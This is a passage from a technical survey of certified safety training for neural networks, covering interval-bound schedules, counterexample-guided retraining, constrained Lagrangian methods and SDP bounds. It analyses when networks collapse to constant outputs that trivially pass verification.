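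The small changes in error may be misleading. A network that always gives the average score for each action has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the scores, averaged over the actions. If that variance is about 0.066, many of the certified networks are constant or nearly so. For the child property, 12 of the 15 final networks have an error of 0.066 or 0.067, despite different sizes and learning rates. For the other property, all five networks trained with the highest learning rate ended at 0.066. One of these runs added only 14 examples, yet the error rose from 0.061 to 0.066, and verification took less than 0.3 seconds in total.

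A network with constant outputs can satisfy both properties. It satisfies the child property if mopping has the lowest of the eight scores, and it satisfies the other because the two scores for mopping are equal, which the property allows. The networks have only six to ten neurons in each of six to ten hidden layers, so all the neurons in a layer could easily become inactive. Every round starts from new random weights, so the process could continue until training happened to produce a collapsed network, which would then pass verification. Zavatteri and colleagues don't report the variance of the scores, so it remains a conjecture that the final networks collapsed. Measuring how much each network's outputs vary across the test set would show whether they did.

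The property affects too few test points for the error to be a good measure of behaviour near children. In 98% of the original data, no child is within 0.6 metres. Another 1.5% violates the property, so a network that satisfies it must produce outputs that differ from those labels.

Counterexample-guided training could also keep producing counterexamples forever, even when a suitable network exists. Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge this but argue from learning theory that training should stop with high probability. Leino and colleagues think repeated retraining takes too much computation for large modern networks, which is part of their case for correcting the outputs at run time instead.

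### Forty collision-avoidance networks

*Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods* (Muraro, 2025) applies the same method to HorizontalCAS, an open-source system modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu. HorizontalCAS has 40 networks with three inputs each. Its original decision table is public, so accuracy is measured against the table instead of labels from an unsafe network. After each failed verification, the procedure adds ten corrected points to the 53,792 training examples and trains the existing network for one more pass.

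All 40 networks passed verification for six properties at once, after an average of about 14 rounds. A network with a constant output could not have passed. The properties require "strong right" for a close intruder on the left, "strong left" for one on the right, and "clear of conflict" for several kinds of distant intruder, and no single output can satisfy all of these when the inequalities are strict.

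The abstract states that certification doesn't affect accuracy, and the text gives the average reduction as 0.0129 percentage points. But the results table gives accuracy as a fraction, so the true reduction is 1.29 percentage points. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 99.48% to 91.40%. Most networks stayed above 97%, which is still a good result, but these reductions contradict the claim of no effect.

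Much of the drop in accuracy may have little to do with safety. In a test of a single property, which requires the output "clear of conflict" for a distant intruder on the left, one network passed after one round but lost 1.14 percentage points of accuracy. The ten extra data points are less than 0.02% of its training data, so random variation from the additional training pass is a more likely cause. A few more passes on the same data might have recovered some of the accuracy.

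Two further properties conflict with the decision table. They require a strong turn in the opposite direction when an intruder is nearby and the previous advice was a weak turn, but the table sometimes recommends something else. Muraro certified each property on the eight networks it applies to, but this took about 45 rounds on average, compared with 11 for the property about a close intruder on the left. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.02 percentage points for one property and 1.31 for the other. Some drop in accuracy is unavoidable wherever the test set contains points at which the table's advice breaks the property, even with a better optimiser or a tighter proof.

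## Schedules and mixed losses in certified robustness training

In image classification, the safety loss already contains the labels, so a constant output can be certified for only one class. Training with interval bounds can still produce a constant output. The usual remedy is to train the network to distinguish the classes before imposing the full robustness requirement.

### Lowering κ and raising ε

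Gowal and colleagues set the pattern in 2018. Their objective is

κ · accuracy loss + (1 − κ) · safety loss,

where the safety loss is the cross-entropy of the worst scores that the interval bounds allow. These are the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. Training starts at κ = 1, with the accuracy loss alone, and then lowers κ steadily while raising the perturbation radius ε from 0 to its target. A final κ of ½ worked well on all their datasets, though they also tried 0 and kept the better result.

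The corresponding penalty weight λ is (1 − κ)/κ, so it rises from 0 to 1 as κ falls from 1 to ½. If κ reaches 0, the accuracy loss drops out of the objective. This is less dangerous than it would be for the ACAS Xu properties, because the safety loss here is never smaller than the accuracy loss, so training can't make it small without classifying the images correctly.

The schedules take up a large part of training. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained on the accuracy loss for 5,000 steps, changed κ and ε over the next 50,000, and kept them at their final values for the remaining 45,000. They found that lowering κ slowly gave more balanced networks with higher ordinary accuracy. They say ε must increase slowly, mainly because the interval bounds inside large networks can otherwise explode.

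In one of their experiments, on MNIST with a target radius of 0.4, none of the networks trained successfully without the ε schedule. The best accuracy was 11.35%, which a network can get by predicting the same digit for every image. Jovanović and colleagues' networks collapsed to the same accuracy under loosened bounds.

The earlier two-class example helps to explain why the schedules work. The margin is 1 at the original image, and the interval half-width is 6 at the full radius, which gives a lower bound of −5. At a fraction t of the full radius, the lower bound is 1 − 6t. Near a constant output, the direction of the pull depends on the weighted average of the two margins:

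κ · 1 + (1 − κ)(1 − 6t) = 1 − 6t(1 − κ).

If this value is positive, larger weights lower the loss, but if it is negative, the loss is lowest when all the scores are zero. With t = 1 and κ = ½ from the start, the value is −2, so training shrinks the scores.

With both schedules, t rises from 0 to 1 while κ falls from 1 to ½, and the value stays positive for the first 58% of the ramp even if training doesn't narrow the intervals. With only the κ schedule, it turns negative after a third of the ramp. The schedules therefore give training time to narrow the intervals while the gradient still favours keeping the classes apart, but they don't remove the pull towards a constant. For the value to be positive at the end of the ramp, the half-width at the full radius must have fallen from 6 to below 2, or below 1 if κ ends at 0.

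Gowal and colleagues also tightened the bounds, with almost no extra computation, by merging the last layer with the comparison between two classes. This is the same step that lowered the bound on Ignore's lead over Report from 11.875 to 8.875. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, with one of the loss functions they tried, it cut the share of images left uncertified by 3.88 percentage points for their smallest network. The benefit was smaller for larger networks.

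Their network for a reduced version of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, performed poorly but had not collapsed. Its certified accuracy was only 6.13%, though they point out that a constant classifier would get 0.1%. Its ordinary accuracy was 15.96%, compared with 51.16% for the same kind of network after ordinary training.

### Better starting weights and fewer inactive neurons

Long schedules take a lot of computation. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that used 900 epochs (passes through the training data) for the warmup alone. They think such long schedules are needed because of exploding interval widths and inactive neurons.

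They address the interval widths with a new choice of starting weights. In a layer with n inputs per neuron, they draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2π)/n, which keeps the average width the same from one layer to the next.

This makes the intervals narrower, but only slightly narrower relative to the signal. For n = 1,024, with independent weights and no biases, the common choice of starting weights multiplies the interval width by 8 per layer and the typical size of the signal by about 0.41. The new choice multiplies the width by 1 and the signal by about 0.055. Relative to the signal, the intervals therefore grow about 20-fold per layer with the common choice and 18-fold with the new one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller signal may harm early training.

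They therefore also add batch normalisation after every hidden layer. This shifts and rescales each neuron's input so that it has a mean of zero and a fixed spread over a batch of training images, then applies a learned scale and shift. Before the learned shift, a neuron whose input varies is positive for some images, so it can't be inactive for all of them. In every layer except the last, which has no batch normalisation after it, batch normalisation also cancels any uniform shrinking of the weights, which would otherwise narrow the intervals without improving the network.

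Two extra penalties apply only during the warmup, and their weight falls to zero as ε reaches its target:

- A tightness penalty compares the average interval width in each layer with the width at the input. It is zero once the layer's width is no more than 1/τ times the input's, where τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1, so there is no reward for shrinking the intervals further.
- A balance penalty compares how much the always-active and always-inactive neurons contribute to the mean and variance of each layer. It applies only if the layer has at least one neuron of each kind, so it can discourage a layer from becoming wholly inactive but can't revive one.

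The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, converted from error rates to accuracy in percent and averaged over five runs. The shorter schedule has 70 epochs, including a 20-epoch ramp, and the longer one has 160, including an 80-epoch ramp.

| Components | Accuracy, short | Certified, short | Accuracy, long | Certified, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain interval training | 40.67 | 29.82 | 42.92 | 30.57 |
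| Batch normalisation | 41.28 | 30.12 | 46.20 | 32.99 |
| Batch normalisation, new starting weights | 41.07 | 30.40 | 45.41 | 32.37 |
| Batch normalisation, both penalties | 41.21 | 30.71 | 47.55 | 33.66 |
| All components | 43.36 | 31.19 | 48.28 | 34.42 |

The new starting weights help little on their own, as the calculation suggests. They help more when combined with the penalties, perhaps because they make the tightness penalty easier to reduce early in training.

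None of these averages is near the constant baseline of 10%. Even with the short schedule, the plain method lost only a few percentage points. Collapse seems to need a more extreme setting, such as Gowal and colleagues' large radius with no ε schedule.

### Why a penalty on interval widths can help

Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, had already tried a more direct penalty. They kept Gowal and colleagues' objective and schedules and added the squared interval width of every neuron in every layer. They report that training became faster and more stable, even though a constant network can reduce the added term to zero, which would seem to encourage collapse.

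After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the share of test images that the network failed to certify was more than 20 percentage points lower with the new method than with the original. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, when ε was raised 2.5 times faster than in Gowal and colleagues' work, the new method converged but the original did not.

The CIFAR-10 result must come from intervals that became narrower relative to the margins. The original method's failure rate can't exceed 100%, so the new method must have failed to certify less than 80% of the images and certified more than 20%. A constant network certifies only 10%, so a collapse can't explain the result. Shrinking all the scores by a common factor can't explain it either, because that never turns a negative bound into a positive one.

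Three features of the penalty probably explain this. First, it grows with the square of the radius, so with the same weights it is only a hundredth as strong at a tenth of the target radius, and the network can learn the classes almost undisturbed. Second, it acts on each layer directly. Third, its effect on a weight depends on what the weight does, because the accuracy loss opposes shrinking weights that separate the classes, while nothing opposes shrinking weights that only add width.

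Because the penalty on the scores uses squares, it is proportional to s², where s is the scale of the last layer's weights, and has zero slope at s = 0. In the two-class example, the accuracy loss has a slope of −½ there, so the sum of the two is never minimised by a constant output, though the best scale may be very small. The safety loss has a slope of +2.5 at s = 0, which can trap training there. The penalty creates no such trap, and it can remove the one from the safety loss by narrowing the intervals enough.

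This explanation depends on the accuracy loss and the schedules. Shi and colleagues warn that without full batch normalisation, training may satisfy their tightness penalty trivially by making the network's outputs small. Morawiecki and colleagues report interval widths several orders of magnitude below those of the original method, and part of that reduction could come from the same shrinking. Their penalty also has no adjustable weight, so it becomes stronger in networks with more neurons. Their final error rates were comparable to those of the original method, so the main gains were in speed and stability.

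They also describe the opposite of collapse, though the two failures might look alike. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, the original method quickly reached about 80% accuracy but certified no images for more than 100 epochs, while a constant network would have certified some. The accuracy loss had dominated training, and the safety loss had not yet made the network provable.

### Smaller boxes and attacks

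The strongest recent methods no longer apply the full interval loss at full strength. Kaulen and colleagues describe two of them, SABR (Müller and colleagues, 2023) and MTL-IBP (De Palma and colleagues, 2024).

SABR first uses a gradient-based search to look for the worst input in the region around the image. It then places a smaller box near that input, with sides τ times as long as the full region's, and computes interval bounds only for this box. It can also multiply the bounds by a constant below 1 before each ReLU, which limits their growth further.

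MTL-IBP leaves the box at full size but mixes two losses:

α · safety loss from interval bounds + (1 − α) · loss at the worst input found.

The true worst-case loss lies between these two losses, and so does the mixture.

The two methods are more alike than they look. In the two-class example, the true margin falls to 0.4 at the worst input and the interval bound is −5. Suppose that the margin changes linearly across the region. A SABR box at the worst corner then has a lower bound of

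0.4 − 5.4τ.

For MTL-IBP, the pull near a constant output depends on the weighted average of −5 and 0.4, which is 0.4 − 5.4α. Larger weights lower the loss if τ or α is below about 0.074. At higher values, shrinking the scores lowers the loss, as in full interval training. The two methods differ in real networks, but τ and α are both meant to limit how much the slack in the bounds affects the weights.

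However, a low loss no longer proves that the network is robust. SABR ignores most of the perturbation region, and a low MTL-IBP loss may come mainly from a weak search for adversarial examples. Certification therefore depends entirely on a verifier that runs after training. For the published MTL-IBP network at ε = 2/255, a fast but incomplete verifier certified 51.35% of the test images and a complete one certified 63.24%. Reporting only the fast verifier's result would have understated this network's certified accuracy by about 12 percentage points. At ε = 8/255, the difference was less than one point.

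Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours of computation for complete verification of their MTL-IBP networks at the smaller radius, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing which networks performed best.

### Comparing whole fronts instead of single networks

Each of these methods has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. For a long time, researchers published one network per method, often without saying how they chose its settings. In 2025, Mao and colleagues introduced CTBench, a benchmark that implements the methods consistently and tunes each one by grid search. Kaulen and colleagues object that Mao and colleagues tuned only for certified accuracy, which sometimes lowered ordinary accuracy considerably.

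Their alternative is to estimate each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which neither kind of accuracy can improve without a loss in the other. An automated search proposes settings, trains a network, and uses the results to predict which settings would extend the front most. It ran three times per method and benchmark, with 100 networks each time. During the search, fast incomplete proofs estimated certified accuracy, and a complete verifier then checked a selection of the best networks.

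The table compares results on CIFAR-10, in percent. For each CTBench network, Kaulen and colleagues picked a network from their own front that they considered similar or better. CROWN-IBP is a variant of interval training that uses tighter linear bounds on the output.

| Radius | Method | Accuracy, CTBench | Certified, CTBench | Accuracy, Kaulen and colleagues | Certified, Kaulen and colleagues |
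|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 69.18 | 55.99 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 76.33 | 60.94 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 80.15 | 64.44 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 79.87 | 64.54 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 | 32.59 | 52.47 | 34.41 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 | 35.34 | 56.06 | 34.26 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
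| Any | Constant output | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The published settings were clearly under-tuned at the smaller radius, where better settings alone raised CROWN-IBP's ordinary accuracy by almost nine percentage points and its certified accuracy by almost four. The evidence of under-tuning is weaker at the larger radius. SABR's new network is three points higher in ordinary accuracy but about one point lower in certified accuracy, and the CTBench network for MTL-IBP is still marginally better on both measures.

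Better tuning also makes recent progress look smaller. At ε = 8/255 in CTBench, MTL-IBP had 5.8 points higher ordinary accuracy than plain interval training, with nearly equal certified accuracy. In the new results, the gap is 3.2 points. It shrinks to 1.6 points when MTL-IBP is compared with another interval-trained network on the new front, which has 52.59% ordinary and 35.09% certified accuracy. At ε = 2/255, the newer methods still have a large advantage in both ordinary and certified accuracy.

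Kaulen and colleagues find that SABR and MTL-IBP have different strengths at small radii. At ε = 2/255, SABR reaches the highest ordinary accuracy, with one network at 81.96% ordinary and 64.11% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. The difference is clearer on Tiny ImageNet at ε = 1/255, where one SABR network has 42.10% ordinary and 27.42% certified accuracy, and one MTL-IBP network has 39.75% and 30.67%.

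This division of strengths doesn't hold at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where all four methods contribute to the combined front. Kaulen and colleagues recommend the two older methods there for high ordinary accuracy and the two newer ones for high certified accuracy. The selected networks in the table don't fit this recommendation well, since SABR has the highest ordinary accuracy and plain interval training the highest certified accuracy. The differences are small enough that the choice of method may not matter much.

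The κ schedule turns out to be important, even though later work had dropped it as unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues found that the best settings for IBP and CROWN-IBP gave more weight to the accuracy loss and often used longer warmups. For SABR and MTL-IBP, τ and α strongly affected the balance between standard and certified accuracy. Since the search changed many settings at once, the gains in the table don't measure the effect of κ alone.

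All these figures are somewhat too high, because both studies chose settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did this to match common practice, then repeated the search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At ε = 2/255, the new fronts were worse throughout. If the networks were never trained on the images set aside, part of the drop could come from the smaller training set.

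The search also required at least 60% ordinary accuracy at the smaller radius and 40% at the larger one. This excludes collapsed networks from the fronts, so the results don't show how often poor settings lead to collapse.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, change the part of the mixture that comes from the search. They first train a teacher network on the worst inputs that a search finds. The teacher is accurate and withstands many attacks but is hard to certify. A student with the same architecture then learns from

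(1 − α) · distance from the teacher + α · safety loss from interval bounds.

The distance compares the teacher's class probabilities for the original image with the student's probabilities for the attacked image. For each class, the gradient with respect to the student's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher gives an image a probability of 0.7 for "cat", training pushes the student's probability towards 0.7, whereas an ordinary label would keep pushing it towards 1.

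Training a student to match a teacher's predictions penalises constant outputs, as long as the teacher has not itself collapsed to a constant output. A constant student can do no better than copy the teacher's average prediction, which is far from the teacher's actual prediction on most images.

Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy to date on several benchmarks. They also report an advantage of up to 5.40 percentage points over a method that copies the teacher's hidden features instead of its outputs. They compared the two in a common setup, which makes under-tuning a less likely explanation for the gap, but tuning can produce gains of this size. Kaulen and colleagues raised SABR's certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 20.96% to 27.42% without changing the method.

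### Collapse, over-regularisation or conflict

Certified networks for CIFAR-10 are still much less accurate than ordinary ones, which can exceed 95%. Every certified network in the comparison is at least 38 percentage points above the constant baseline in ordinary accuracy and 22 points above it in certified accuracy, so complete collapse doesn't explain the gap.

Partial collapse, where a network never predicts some of the classes, is harder to rule out. A network that never predicts one of the ten classes can be at most 90% accurate, and one that never predicts five of them can be at most 50% accurate. The SABR network with 81.96% accuracy can therefore be missing at most one class. A network with 48.51% accuracy could be missing five, but only if it were almost perfect on the rest. Recall for each class would show whether any are missing.

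Much of the accuracy lost at ε = 2/255 comes from over-regularisation, meaning that training restricts the network more than robustness requires. The 81.96% SABR network has 12.8 points more ordinary accuracy and 8.1 points more certified accuracy than the tuned IBP network, so robustness didn't require the IBP network's lower accuracy. A network in the 2026 verification competition did better still, with 83.54% ordinary accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy.

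The case is less clear at ε = 8/255, where loose proofs of the finished networks explain little of the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained MTL-IBP with its published settings, the network classified 54.34% of the test images correctly without an attack and 38.06% under attack. No proof method could certify more than 38.06%, so most of the gap consists of images on which the network is vulnerable.

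Robustness with the correct label implies accuracy, so the two don't conflict directly. But a network of limited size, trained on limited data, may still have to misclassify some images to become robust on others. Four methods all stop at a certified accuracy of about 35%, which could be a sign of such a limit. However, all four rely on interval bounds, so they may share a restriction that other methods would not have.

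One comparison favours the second explanation. Gowal and colleagues quote a network trained only on attacks, without bounds, that had 87.30% ordinary accuracy and withstood an attack at ε = 8/255 on 47.04% of the test images. Both figures are far above those of the certified networks. However, surviving one attack does not prove robustness, and a stronger attack might succeed on many of those images. Over-regularisation is still the more likely cause of most of the remaining loss, but a real conflict remains possible until someone certifies a network with similar accuracy.

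## Accuracy as the objective, safety as a constraint

Instead of giving the safety loss a weight, training can set a limit c on it and look for the most accurate network within that limit:

minimise accuracy loss, subject to safety loss ≤ c.

Only c = 0 guarantees a certified network.

### A network that no penalty weight selects

The three networks below are invented.

| Network | Accuracy loss | Safety loss | Total with penalty weight λ |
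|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 + 0.2λ |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 + 0.1λ |
| Constant | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The middle network has a lower total than the accurate one only if λ is above 4.5, and a lower total than the constant only if λ is below 1.93, so no λ gives it the lowest total. The accurate network has the lowest total when λ is below about 3.2, and the constant does when λ is above that. With the constraint c = 0.1, only the middle network and the constant qualify, and the middle network is the solution because it is more accurate.

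With c = 0, only the constant satisfies the constraint, so it is still the solution. If a certified network with an accuracy loss of 0.30 were also available, that network would be the solution instead. A constant therefore ranks behind every certifiable network that fits the examples better, which in practice puts it last, but the constraint doesn't exclude it. A low enough limit on the accuracy loss would exclude it, as with ART.

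At c = 0, a penalty with a large enough λ can in principle do as well as a constraint, and the two then differ mainly in how training reaches a solution.

### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The usual way to train under a constraint is to build the Lagrangian,

accuracy loss + λ · (safety loss − c), with λ ≥ 0,

and to minimise it over the network's weights while maximising it over λ, which is now a Lagrange multiplier. If a network breaks the limit, the maximum over λ is infinite. If it respects the limit, the best choice of λ makes the second term zero and leaves the accuracy loss. The minimum over networks is therefore the solution of the constrained problem.

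Training alternates between a gradient step on the weights and an update of the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (safety loss − c)).

The multiplier rises while the network exceeds the limit and falls when there is slack. Setting the step size η to zero reduces the method to a fixed penalty.

Suppose that c = 0.1 and η = 1, and that training finds the network with the lowest total after every update. Starting from zero, λ rises by 0.1 at each step while the accurate network has the lowest total. At λ = 3.3, the constant network has the lowest total instead. It has slack of 0.1, so λ falls back to 3.2 and training returns to the accurate network. Training then switches between these two forever. It never reaches the middle network, which is the right answer under the constraint, because no value of λ gives that network the lowest total.

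The augmented Lagrangian method fixes this by adding a quadratic penalty on the excess over the limit. With λ = 0 and a penalty of 50 times the squared excess, the accurate network's total is 0.05 + 50 · 0.01 = 0.55. The middle network has no excess, so its total is 0.5, the lowest of the three.

Multipliers behave differently when c = 0, because the safety loss is never negative and so λ can rise but never fall. A safety measure that can be negative avoids this. For instance, the upper bound on Ignore's lead over Report becomes negative once Report is certain to be ahead, and λ can then fall.

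### The case against fixed penalties

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that non-negotiable requirements should be imposed as constraints. A fixed penalty weight may not be able to produce the right solution, and finding a usable weight takes repeated training runs. Lowering the weight also relaxes the requirement in a way that looks like ordinary tuning, whereas raising the constraint's limit c visibly changes the problem.

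Their example of a problem whose solution a weighted sum cannot reach is minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. The solution is x = arcsin ε. The weighted sum cos x + λ sin x is concave, so its minimum is at an end of the range. If λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the constraint. If λ is above 1, it is at 0, which is stricter than the constraint requires.

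This example penalises sin x itself, so reducing sin x keeps lowering the penalty even after the constraint holds. A safety loss is zero once the constraint holds. If the penalty is λ · max(0, sin x − ε) with ε = 0.5, any λ above √3 (about 1.73) gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only violations, from their criticism. Their first argument therefore applies less strongly to a safety loss multiplied by λ than to weighted sums in general. Their argument about tuning still applies, since nobody knows in advance how large λ has to be.

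Their main experiment contains a real collapse. A linear classifier has to separate 400 points from two equally common classes while giving class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. A classifier that always predicts class 0 meets this requirement. They tried the same 20 values as penalty weights and as step sizes η for the Lagrangian. The table shows the results for six of these values, in percent.

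| Value | Average probability, penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Average probability, Lagrangian | Accuracy, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49.96 | 99.75 | 59.56 | 96.25 |
| 0.1 | 50.17 | 99.75 | 70.00 | 84.25 |
| 1 | 54.24 | 99.50 | 70.00 | 84.25 |
| 2.15 | 74.98 | 74.00 | 70.00 | 84.25 |
| 4.6 | 88.89 | 50.25 | 70.00 | 84.25 |
| 100 | 99.50 | 50.00 | 70.00 | 84.25 |

For weights of 4.6 and above, accuracy fell to within a quarter of a percentage point of the constant baseline of 50%. The Lagrangian method reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes. Its multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the weights tried, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a usable fixed weight. The penalty also kept rewarding probabilities above 70%. A penalty on only the shortfall below 70% would not have rewarded raising the average to 99.5%.

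Accuracy falls to 84.25% because the requirement is combined with a linear model and the cross-entropy loss. A more flexible classifier could meet the requirement and still get every answer correct. It could give class 0 a probability close to 1 on its own points and 0.4 on the others, which averages 70%.

In another experiment, they needed seven training runs to find a penalty weight that left about half of a network's connections active. A constrained run took only 1.6% longer than a penalised one, and earlier work they cite solved the same problem in one run.

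### Unstable multipliers and other objections

Deep-learning researchers long avoided Lagrangian training. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) explains that the standard method fully solves an unconstrained optimization problem after each multiplier update, and that these updates can interfere with stochastic gradient descent. Alternating single updates to the network weights and the multipliers removes most of the extra computation, but does not remove the instability.

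*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) traces the instability to the multiplier being a running sum of past violations. After a long period of violation, the multiplier is large, and it stays large for a while after the network has met the limit. The network then moves further inside the limit than necessary, the multiplier shrinks too far, and the cycle repeats. In safety training, this overshoot could push λ past the threshold at which a constant has the lowest total loss.

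Their remedy borrows from control engineering. A PI controller sets the multiplier to

κᵢ · (sum of all violations so far) + κₚ · (current violation),

with a floor of zero. The second term drops as soon as the violation does, which damps the swings. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that this rule is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, though only when training takes a single gradient step between multiplier updates. In the sine example, plain updates oscillate or get stuck at an end of the range, while the PI rule found the right answer for all eight limits that Ramirez and colleagues tested. The price is another setting to tune. They also acknowledge that with non-convex problems there is no guarantee of reaching the best solution.

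Another objection is that a constraint satisfied on the training data may fail on new data. This objection applies to local robustness, where each new image defines a new region, but not to a sound bound over a fixed region, such as the input region of an ACAS Xu property.

Kheterpal and Jeannin, in *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training*, suggest that a network forced to stay safe at every step might remain stuck near its starting weights. They propose an "exploration budget", a number of steps during which the network is allowed to be unsafe. If it is still unsafe when the budget runs out, training returns to the last safe weights. If the network gave a constant output at those weights, training would resume from that constant solution. Their paper is a plan for experiments on ACAS Xu and has no results. Lagrangian training is less likely to get stuck this way,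 because the network is allowed to violate the safety constraint until training ends.

### An exact constraint on a very small network

Chung, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis*, removed the looseness of the proof altogether. Their network has two inputs, ten hidden neurons and two outputs, with about 50 parameters. It learns the function

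(x₁² + sin x₂, x₂² + sin x₁)

for inputs between −1 and 1, and its output must stay out of the square in which both values lie between 1 and 2. They compute the exact set of possible outputs by splitting it into pieces, up to 2¹⁰ for ten neurons, and a linear program measures how far each piece overlaps the forbidden square.

Adding the constraint stopped the output from entering the square but raised the mean squared error from 0.0039 to 0.0127. Some increase is unavoidable because the target function itself enters the square, for example at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where both of its values are about 1.84.

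The constrained network had not collapsed to a constant output. The best constant output is the average of the target, which lies outside the forbidden square and has an error of about 0.72, more than 50 times the network's error.

The computation took about five hours, compared with half a second for ordinary training. Chung and colleagues don't use a multiplier. Each iteration follows the gradient of the error and then the gradient of any overlap, which is close to using a penalty with a fixed weight, so the result is better evidence for using exact proofs than for using constraints instead of penalties.

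### Two spheres

*Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds* (Soletskyi and Dalrymple, 2024) combines a constraint with a bound that is much tighter than interval bounds but takes much less computation than an exact proof. The task comes from *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), which investigated why very accurate classifiers still make errors close to most inputs. Each data point is equally likely to lie on either of two spheres centred on the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network assigns a point x to the inner sphere if its score f(x) is negative and to the outer sphere if the score is positive.

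The safety property is that f(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the ball of radius 1. A network that satisfies it classifies every point of the inner class correctly, so its recall for that class is 1. A network that gives the same negative score to every input also satisfies the property, but its accuracy is 50%. Safety and accuracy don't conflict here because the two spheres are perfectly separable, as *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) points out.

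Ordinary training isn't enough to make a network safe. Soletskyi and Dalrymple say that a network trained to perfect accuracy still gives positive scores to some points in the inner ball, which a gradient-based search can find. Networks that become both perfectly accurate and safe have weights so large that incomplete methods can't certify them.

The region also fills the whole inner part of the input space, unlike the small balls used in image robustness. Splitting it into pieces quickly becomes impractical because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the dimension.

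### The semidefinite bound

A ReLU neuron with input x and output z satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0,

and no other z does. Now put the number 1, the network's inputs and all the neurons' outputs into one list v, and let P = vvᵀ be the matrix of all products of two entries. The last condition becomes z² = xz, which simply equates two entries of P. The condition that the input lies in the unit ball says that the squared inputs, which are on the diagonal of P, add up to at most 1.

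All these conditions are linear in P, but the problem is difficult because P must come from a single list v. Semidefinite programming (SDP) replaces this requirement with a weaker one, that uᵀPu ≥ 0 for every vector u. Every matrix that comes from a real input satisfies the relaxed conditions, so the largest score over all matrices that satisfy them is a sound bound. Unlike the exact maximum, this bound can be computed in polynomial time.

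The semidefinite relaxation has a clear advantage on a simple function, the sum of ReLU(xᵢ) over all d inputs, whose true maximum over the unit ball is √d. In the relaxation, the square of each neuron's output is at most the entry for xᵢ², and these entries add up to at most 1, so the bound is also √d. Interval bounds give d, and the usual linear limits on each ReLU give (d + √d)/2. In 40 dimensions, the true maximum and the semidefinite bound are both 6.3, compared with 40 for intervals and 23.2 for linear limits.

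According to *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), linear methods do badly here because they enclose the ball in a box before bounding the neurons, and the corners of that box are √d times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. For random networks with one hidden layer, Soletskyi and Dalrymple prove that the linear bounds grow at least in proportion to d as the network gets wider. The semidefinite bound doesn't grow with d on a ball, and on a box it grows at most in proportion to √d.

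### The dual and the alternating updates

The semidefinite problem is to maximise ⟨C, P⟩ + c₀ subject to A(P) = a and P being positive semidefinite, where ⟨C, P⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of C and P. A, a, C and c₀ depend on the network's weights, so training on this bound directly would mean solving the maximisation again after every change to the weights.

The dual problem avoids this. It looks for a vector y that minimises aᵀy + c₀ while the matrix S = Aᵀ(y) − C is positive semidefinite. For any such y,

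⟨C, P⟩ = aᵀy − ⟨S, P⟩ ≤ aᵀy,

so aᵀy + c₀ is a sound bound even if y isn't optimal. Training can therefore adjust the proof and the network together. It minimises the accuracy loss over the weights, y and S, subject to aᵀy + c₀ ≤ 0 and the equation for S.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple use an augmented Lagrangian for both constraints and update one group of variables at a time, a scheme known as the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM):

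1. Solve a system of linear equations for the best y.
2. Find the best S by removing the negative eigenvalues from a symmetric matrix.
3. Update the multiplier on the equation for S, and repeat the first two steps until the equation holds within a tolerance δ.
4. Update the multiplier on the bound aᵀy + c₀ ≤ 0.
5. Take one gradient step on the network's weights, recompute A, a, C and c₀, and start again.

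The time for each pass grows with the cube of the matrix size, which is 281 for the largest network.

The tolerance is the critical setting. If it is too large, the bound is inaccurate and the network ends up unsafe. If it is too small, nearly all the computation goes into the proof and the weights hardly change. A separate solver recomputes the bound at the end, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the accuracy of the training steps.

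### Why too strict a penalty holds the score near zero

The quadratic penalty on the bound has strength 1/(2ρ). Soletskyi and Dalrymple remark that if ρ is too small, the penalty forces the score close to zero from the start and the network has difficulty becoming accurate. Loose bounds create the same pull towards a constant output.

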